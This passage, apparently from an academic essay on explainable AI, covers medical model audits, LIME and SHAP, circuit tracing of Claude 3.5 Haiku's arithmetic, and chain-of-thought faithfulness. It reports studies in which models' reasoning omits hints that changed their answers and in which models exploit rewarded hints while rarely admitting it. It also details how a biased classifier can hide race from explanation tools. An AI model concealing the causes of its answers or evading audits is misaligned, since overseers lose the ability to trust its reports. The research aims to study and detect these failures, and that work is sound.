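*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) says that retraining with another feature closely correlated with asthma would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk. A record of treatment seems the obvious candidate, but doctors need the prediction before they decide on treatment, so they would have to ask the model about a patient who gets no intensive care. If nearly all the asthmatics in the records did get it, the model has very few cases from which to learn that patient's risk.

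### Sullivan and Beisbart on what limits understanding

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. She uses the term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin needs most of its neighbours to be of its own kind. Anyone can follow every move, but even complete knowledge of the program shows only how segregation could arise. The model began to explain real cities two decades later, when researchers found some evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move.

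Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, and it can support understanding because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that a patient has the disease. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts whether a person is gay from five photographs. Given one gay and one straight person, it identifies the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth, but the network also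 responds to grooming and to the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Sullivan does not discuss the asthma case, but it supports her view that transparency is not enough. The pneumonia model was readable, yet anyone who took its asthma curve as a fact about the disease would have been wrong. The case gives less support to her view that opacity does little harm, because the researchers discovered the weak link between model and disease by reading a model. She does accept that modellers need a rough idea of what a network relies on, to rule out, for example, one that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

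Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replies that a strong link would not be enough either. He asks whether a scientist who uses a trained network to predict a thunderstorm understands why it occurs. The network's prediction amounts to an argument: the atmosphere is in this state now, the network correctly maps present states to later ones, and so there will be a storm. To explain the storm, the argument would also need something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The network may contain one, but the scientist doesn't know whether it does, and she couldn't find out from even excellent evidence that the network tracks correlations in the weather.

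The asthma pattern supports this, since it was a real correlation that the model captured well, but it did not explain why anyone survived. Sullivan could answer that she asks for evidence about causes or dependencies in the world, so even a well-tested correlation leaves the link uncertain. Beisbart notes that her definition is not entirely clear on this. He is less fair when he says that she ignores explanations of how things actually come about, since she discusses Deep Patient and the face classifier in those terms.

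Beisbart attributes the problem to scientists lacking a description of what the network does in terms of the thing it predicts. The pneumonia model comes with such a description, in terms of age, fever and asthma, yet the problem remains. His paper also makes a point that fits the case better, which is that researchers can infer a cause by changing a model's inputs only if no cause missing from the model changes along with them. To know that, they must already know much of the explanation. In the pneumonia case, intensive care was such a missing cause.

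### Would testing have caught the rule?

Rudin (2019) argued for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. She values them because they are accurate on tabular data, such as these medical records, and because people can find mistakes in them. Caruana (2017) argued similarly in a talk that even if a model trained on a million patients has an AUC of 0.95, an expert must be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it.

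Both arguments fit the pneumonia model, but a readable model can still be too large to check in full. The model for hospital readmissions used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to go through them all, and they could easily have missed a term as misleading as the one for asthma.

The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, thought that careful testing matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while a plausible but false theory about cancer led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer. London also stressed that less accurate models harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

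Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, support this position with a theory they call *computational reliabilism*. It holds that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the person does not follow the steps. They developed the theory for scientific simulations. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medical AI, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning more generally.

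Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable, and the asthma rule is a hard test for these sources. One is verification and validation, which includes comparing results with observations. The 4,352 test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care, and the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. It would also have improved accuracy on records from other hospitals if those hospitals treated asthmatics in the same way. Running the model silently alongside doctors wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the doctors would have gone on sending asthmatics to intensive care.

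Another source is robustness analysis, which checks whether different models agree. The rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M all rated asthma as lowering the risk, so their agreement would have supported the rule. The third source, a history of successful use, did not exist for a new system. Expert knowledge, the remaining source, did expose the problem, but Durán and Formanek rate it as rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

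Reliabilists still have a good answer. Durán and Formanek define validation relative to a model's intended use, and this model was meant to help decide whom to admit. Validating it for that use would require knowing what happens to patients whom doctors send home because of its predictions. London made much the same point about the case. He argued that the model was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake was to expect it to show who needs care. He added that treatment affects every patient's outcome, not just asthmatics'. The repaired model therefore has the same problem, since deleting the asthma term leaves 55 others estimated from data on the same treated patients.

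So reliabilists can reject the model without examining how it works, but only if somebody knows how the hospitals produced the data and sees why that matters. A clinical trial could have supplied the missing evidence, at the risk of some asthmatic patients' lives, but the average result might still have looked good. If one patient in 50 had asthma and the model was wrong about all of them, its overall accuracy would fall by no more than two percentage points. Humphreys has raised the general objection to reliabilism that a process can be right nearly all the time and still make a few errors so serious that nobody should trust it.

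Testers can also probe an opaque network by entering the same patients with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. Nobody seems to have done this with the neural networks of the 1990s, although it would have shown whether they had learned the rule. Testing each of the 46 inputs this way is easy, but there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three, and a doctor would still have to judge which results looked wrong.

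### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

The people who caught the asthma rule were reviewing models before use. Philosophers disagree about what a doctor needs when she instead receives a prediction about one patient. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that favouring interpretability may be a "lethal prejudice". It points out that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to value interpretability. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* holds that even approximate explanations of a black box can make clinicians who use it more accurate.

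Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether explanations have that effect. They asked 101 American radiologists each to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans, which gave 2,020 assessments. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

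Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a bare diagnosis. However, GPT-4's diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases when it was asked for step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it wasn't, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

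Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of those that came without it. When given ranked lists, they accepted a wrong top diagnosis 63–80% of the time.

Other studies have found small or mixed effects from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that diagnosis improved in 23 of 34 studies, but many of these gains may be due more to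 the AI than to the explanations. In one of these studies, neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions alone, and only to 88.5% when explanations were added.

The study closest to the asthma case gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and that biased advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, though they may not have caused the harm, since biased advice can mislead people without any explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the research, in which almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice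 from bad.

These results count against relying on the doctor at the bedside to catch a model's mistakes. They don't undermine Rudin's case for readable models, because the reviewers in the pneumonia project had time to study a whole model and could ask colleagues about strange-looking rules. A doctor with one asthmatic patient who sees "asthma: −0.3" next to the predicted risk might object at once, or she might assume that the number reflects something she didn't know.

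## A biased classifier with an innocent-looking explanation

The figure "asthma: −0.3" comes directly from the pneumonia model's formula. A neural network's formula has no separate term for each input, so anyone who wants a similar list for one of its decisions has to calculate it with separate software. The result is a feature attribution, which divides one output into positive and negative contributions from the inputs.

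*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a list can be badly wrong. It describes a classifier built to rate defendants' risk of reoffending by race alone. Two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, mostly attributed its ratings to a number unrelated to race.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple surrogate model around one decision. It makes many altered copies of the person's record by adding random noise, runs the opaque model on each copy, and looks for a linear formula *g* that imitates the results. It picks the formula with the lowest value of

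Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² · π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and the sum runs over the altered copies x′. The factor π(x′) makes copies that resemble the original count more, and Ω(g) is a penalty for each input the formula uses. The weights in the chosen formula are the explanation.

In the toy credit model, the refused applicant has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5. If the copies stay very close to her figures, the best formula is 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 3, which is exact there. If they scatter more widely, some represent people less than a month behind, for whom a further month lowers the score by at most 1 point, so the weight on arrears is closer to zero than −4. The applicant's case doesn't determine how widely to scatter the copies.

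SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who contributed. SHAP treats the inputs as the contributors and compares the applicant with a baseline, which is another applicant or an average over many. The Shapley value of input j is

φj = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

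The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j, where |S| is the size of the group and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The formula gives the average change in the score when input j switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's, across all the orders in which the inputs could switch.

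Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. Suppose the baseline is someone who earns 2,000 euros a month and owes nothing, with a score of 4. Income lowers the score from 4 to 2 if it switches first and from 1 to −1 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is −2. Arrears lower the score from 4 to 1 if they switch first and from 2 to −1 if they switch second, so their value is −3. Shapley values always add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's, which here is −5.

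Other baselines give other answers for the same applicant and the same model:

| Baseline (income, arrears) | Baseline's score | Income | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | +0.75 | −2.75 |

Her income counts against her in the first row, makes no difference in the second and helps her in the third. All three rows are correct, because each compares her with a different person. A lender that doesn't want to discuss income can present the second row. In practice SHAP usually averages over a reference group, so the lender chooses a group instead of a person.

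### Hiding race from both methods

LIME and SHAP both run the model on invented records. Slack and colleagues imitated LIME by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value. If we did this to the toy applicant's figures, about 16% of the copies would have a negative income and about 7% would have negative arrears. SHAP's mixtures can be just as implausible. For example, a 19-year-old might be given somebody else's twenty years in the same job. A classifier that can recognise such records can treat them differently from real ones.

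Slack and colleagues built a classifier with three parts: a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector. It applied the biased rule to any record that the detector classified as real, and the harmless rule to everything else. They trained the detector to tell real records from copies altered in the way LIME or SHAP would alter them.

They tried this on three data sets. COMPAS, named after a risk score used in American courts, covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the biased rule sorted them by whether they were African-American. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, which the rule sorted by their share of white residents. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, whom the rule sorted by gender. The harmless rule used a made-up number uncorrelated with race for the first two data sets, and loan payments as a share of income for the third.

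| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The middle columns give the share of test records for which race or gender no longer ranked first. For one defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the made-up number received a weight of 0.42.

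The disguised classifier kept its bias out of LIME's explanations while deciding every test case exactly as the biased rule would have. This was harder with SHAP. On Communities and Crime, SHAP never ranked race first, but the classifier also departed from the biased rule in a quarter of cases. When the harmless rule combined two made-up numbers, race lost first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Shapley values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the credit over several inputs.

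The attack also needs a good detector, and a classifier designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. A company would therefore have to guess which method a regulator would use, or design the classifier to deceive both.

LIME's output accurately described how the classifier treated the defendants LIME had invented, but it was false as an explanation of a real defendant's rating, so it fails the factivity condition. It also fails Woodward's test. As long as the detector still classified a real record as real, changing the made-up number in it would not change the rating, but changing the defendant's race would reverse it.

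Simpler evidence would have exposed the bias. The version of the classifier built to fool LIME gave every African-American defendant in the test data one rating and everyone else the other. A table of actual ratings by race would have shown this immediately. Reading the code would have shown it too, as the code contained a detector with no legitimate purpose.

### Misleading attributions without a deceiver

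An attribution can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. Early evidence of this came from image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps did not show what the networks had learned.

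Such checks can rule out a bad method, but they cannot show which of two surviving methods is more correct, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They also found that SHAP's output for a 96%-accurate breast-cancer classifier was hard to tell apart from its output for the same classifier trained on random labels.

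Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. People often use attributions to find out how a model's output would change if an input changed slightly. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function. For a class of models as rich as neural networks, no way of reading such attributions is guaranteed to predict the effect of a small change better than random guessing.

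The attributions have to account for the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's, so they depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. Someone could alter the model there and change her attributions without affecting her own prospects.

In the second row of the toy table, income has a value of 0, even though every extra 1,000 euros a month would raise the applicant's score by 2. The lender would approve her despite the arrears if her income were above 2,000 euros. Yet she could easily conclude from the 0 that earning more wouldn't help. Bilodeau and colleagues found the same inference in a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the trial's result.

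A worst-case theorem does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models in use, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with different inputs. For the toy applicant, a single run with a higher income would be enough.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation gives its reader new information about the model. They compare the set of all models that would have given the same output with the subset that would also have given the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex than the full set, where a set's complexity is how well its models can fit random labels.

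Suppose the applicant learns that her score is −1 and that, near her figures, it rises by 2 per unit of income and falls by 4 per month of arrears. If she knows the model is linear, she can write down the whole formula. If she knows only that it is some smooth function, she has learned almost nothing, because the function could turn sharply just beyond her figures. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Attributions are therefore least informative about complicated models, where people most want them. A developer can fix this by also stating that the model is simple, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant, but somebody then has to check that statement.

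*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The ranking can also depend on the kind of model. In an example from *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), two kinds of model rate the same defendant high-risk, but the top-ranked input is prior convictions for one (38%) and age for the other (42%).

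Attribution still helps developers find faults. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied it to language models' mistakes on four benchmarks. On three, highlighting the influential parts of the input was enough to show what had gone wrong in most cases. On mathematics problems, many mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the model's internal states.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

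Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that LIME and similar methods cannot give a refused applicant proof that the lender made a mistake. In their example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. Even if she is right to find this absurd, it shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for somebody with figures close to hers. Most models are wrong in some cases, so the lender can admit this and still stand by its decision about her.

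They identify three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a reason to reverse the decision by its own standards. One is an error in the data. If a clerk typed 1.5 months of arrears instead of 0.5, the applicant needs to see the figure and run the model with the correct one. An attribution of "arrears: −3" wouldn't reveal the mistake unless the letter also listed the figure. Another is information that the model didn't consider but that overrides its prediction, such as proof of innocence for a student whom a detection system has accused of cheating.

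The remaining kind comes from training many models by the same procedure and comparing their decisions. Suppose 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so the lender can't be very certain that the model it used is right.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave the lender's own principles unchallenged, so their conclusion is too narrow for complaints about discrimination. Someone who objects to the use of race has to show only that race affected the decision, not that the decision was inaccurate. A trustworthy attribution would be good evidence of that, but Slack and colleagues showed how to fake attributions.

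### Idealisation as a defence

Rudin's objection that approximations are bound to be wrong somewhere applies even to surrogate models that aren't designed to mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that strict fidelity to the truth has never been a requirement in science.

A surrogate for the toy model shows why a false explanation can be harmless. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her score is 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 3. If she paid off all her arrears, this formula would give her a score of 5, whereas the real model would give her 2. The lender approves any score above 1, so she would be approved either way. As long as her income stays at 1,000 euros, the false formula gives the right decision for every level of arrears. It is also easier to use than the true one.

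Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations of this kind. He thinks a brief account that predicts what the system will do is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, for example, it gives its two or three main reasons, and nobody expects scans of the councillors' brains. He also cites a risk-assessment tool with 137 inputs whose results other researchers could predict from just a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. He accepts that deeper explanations are necessary when the short account predicts badly, when the system malfunctions, or when nobody knows how to interpret a pattern, as with asthma and pneumonia.

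The innocent explanation of the COMPAS classifier fails Zerilli's own test. Since the made-up number was unrelated to race, someone who used it to predict the ratings would be right about half the time. But they would need a collection of real ratings to discover this. Zerilli also says we can assume a machine's good faith, because such systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. This is true of Slack and colleagues' classifier, but the motive would belong to the company that built it.

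In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers what he calls the rationalisation objection, which holds that a method like LIME only rationalises a decision, because the surrogate computes something quite different from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. A conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, applies this to LIME: the surrogate leaves out inputs that made no important difference and highlights the ones that did, for readers without technical training.

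Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations of many opaque models cannot meet the factivity condition, so he gives up on explaining those models in the traditional sense. He thinks approximations can provide understanding instead, as what Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods".

Fleisher's defence is convincing for the surrogate formula above, and the COMPAS case doesn't refute it. An idealisation may leave out what made little difference, but LIME's account of the disguised classifier left out the only thing that made any, so by Fleisher's standard it was a bad idealisation. But good and bad idealisations look alike to the person who receives them. An applicant who receives three weights from her bank cannot find out what the bank left out, whereas physicists who ignore air resistance know that they are ignoring it and can measure when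 it matters.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

Bordt and colleagues published their paper some months before Fleisher's and don't discuss idealisation by name, but they explain why a defence drawn from science may not apply to a refused loan. Scientists and developers usually share an interest in getting the explanation right, and Bordt and colleagues call such contexts cooperative. A bank that expects a customer to challenge its decision is in an adversarial context, and has an incentive to offer whichever explanation is hardest to dispute.

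It can choose among legitimate options without lying or building a detector. When Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one prediction about one person's income, they got markedly different answers about which inputs mattered. They also trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions and found that SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In another example, restricting SHAP's reference group to one part of the population moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

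They conclude that a complicated model has no "unique, true reason" for a decision. The three rows for the toy applicant show that this is right about dividing up the credit. But other questions about a decision do have definite answers, such as whether the classifier would have rated the same defendant differently if only the entry for race had changed.

A regulator who receives only the bank's explanation cannot tell whether it came from the model that made the decision, or what a different baseline would have shown. She can ask for the method, its settings and the reference group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to unstated choices of this kind. She can also ask how often the explanations predict the bank's real decisions, but all this information would come from the bank too.

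If the bank lets the regulator run the model herself, Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore its explanations and test the decisions directly. Slack and colleagues designed their disguise to fool a regulator who runs the model and applies LIME or SHAP to it herself, so she would do better to submit realistic records of her own choosing, compare the results by race, and then change the entry for race in individual records.

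With the code and training data, she could do more, including searching for a detector. Even then, Bordt and colleagues see no principled way for her to object to the bank choosing one reasonable model or dataset over another, although the choice affects the explanations. They think a society unwilling to leave a bank this much discretion would have to forbid black boxes for such decisions and require models that people can read.

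## A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its own answer, whereas a refused applicant cannot ask the bank's network why it refused her. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared one such explanation with what had happened inside the model. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. They asked it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

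Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers traced different steps inside Haiku. Two calculations ran side by side. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other gave the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

### Tracing the sum

Most hidden units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a *replacement model*, in which 30 million "features" imitate Haiku's hidden units. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something that people can name. To interpret the arithmetic features, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band,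 and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

The replacement imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The researchers also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them.

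They then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps behind one output. Its arrows show how much each feature contributes to the next. In the toy credit model, the graph for the refused applicant would have arrows to the score of +0.5 from h1 and −1.5 from h2, which add up to her score of −1. A language model's graph has far more arrows, so the researchers delete the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

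An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test such hypotheses, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and according to the graph, it does so by first identifying the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

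The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in many texts that contain no explicit sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, Haiku has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. On Woodward's account, the feature therefore helps to explain the last digit of the year.

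This experiment doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would substitute the feature for 1 and 4, which also gives a last digit of 5 but carries nothing. Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 should then drop to 85 if it carried, or stay at 95 if it relied on the rough estimate of 92.

The kind of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used can distort the order of steps. In a toy network whose workings researchers already knew, it turned a chain of steps into several single steps in parallel, while still reproducing the network's behaviour. School addition is also a chain of steps, and the graph for Haiku shows two parallel calculations. The evidence that Haiku looks up the last digit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never carries.

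### How much the method covers

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether Haiku had no plan or the replacement model had missed it.

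Interventions have limits too. The researchers' method of intervening guaranteed that some of the effects they measured inside the model would agree with the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the final output. They also sometimes had to push features far beyond their normal range. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. A change that large shows what the features can do, but they may do less in ordinary use.

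The 2025 graphs could not show why attention moved information from one word to another, which hid an important step in how Haiku finds opposites. Anthropic's researchers later extended the graphs to attention, which confirmed some of their earlier guesses and revealed mechanisms they had not expected. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions of this work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. But each graph still covers a single prompt, whereas the account of the network that adds modulo 113 covers every sum. Even when an account is that general, different accounts may pass the same tests.

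### Reasons and causes

Haiku's reply is a good answer to the question of why 36 + 59 is 95. A pupil can follow it and see that the answer is right. Philosophers call this a justifying reason, and it can be a good one even if it played no part in reaching the answer, as when a mathematician guesses a result and finds the proof a week later.

The reply fails the factivity condition as an explanation of how Haiku produced "95". The part about 6 and 9 is close to the truth, but the carrying and the column of tens do not match anything in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text, which came from people who did carry the 1. If so, Haiku would have given the same reply whatever method it had used, so the reply is not evidence about the method.

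People make similar mistakes about themselves. For their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour often fall back on shared ideas about what would be a plausible cause. Haiku's explanation seems to have a similar origin.

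### Testing whether a model can report its own states

A self-report is evidence about an internal state only if a different state would have led to a different report. Researchers can test this directly in a language model by changing the state.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who led the addition study, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, reported and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so these successes were not lucky guesses.

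In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as intended. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier activity, not only on the visible text.

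In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, although this advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

These results show that some reports depend on internal states, so the addition example does not justify dismissing every self-report. But a method that fails four times in five under favourable conditions is no use to someone who needs to know why a model gave a particular answer.

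### Reasoning written before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has already written is part of the input for the next piece. A chain of thought can therefore help to cause the answer, unlike Haiku's explanation, which came after it.

A model's written reasoning can still leave out causes of its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions. A hint might say that a professor favoured a certain answer, or show that answer in what looked like a leaked marking key. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.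 Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often, but their reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the main experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each one 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, any reasoning that contained certain key words, such as "professor", counted as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three language models judged the rest.

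| What the hint said | Judged to rely on the hint | Key words or panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

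The result in the row about the professor depends heavily on the definition. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the judge found that the argument for the answer relied on something else. Someone reading such reasoning would learn that the hint was present, but not that it changed the answer.

Across all hints, the judge's figure was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks the gap is probably due to his more explicit hints, his judge's broader definition and possible changes to the model. A model's score can therefore change with the test and the model's version.

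The design may also slightly understate how often models report a hint's influence. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes choose the hinted answer by chance, and there is then no influence to report. This would distort the score most for hints that rarely work. The hint about an earlier conversation, which had the lowest score, changed only 650 answers, compared with 3,232 for the unauthorised one.

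Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. An auditor who could read that model's reasoning would therefore usually learn of the hint, while a user who saw only its answers would not.

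Models' reasoning also misrepresents their answers to ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between answers. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a plausible argument each time, the arguments cannot both be the real reason, and something missing from both is probably pushing it towards "yes". The paper found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

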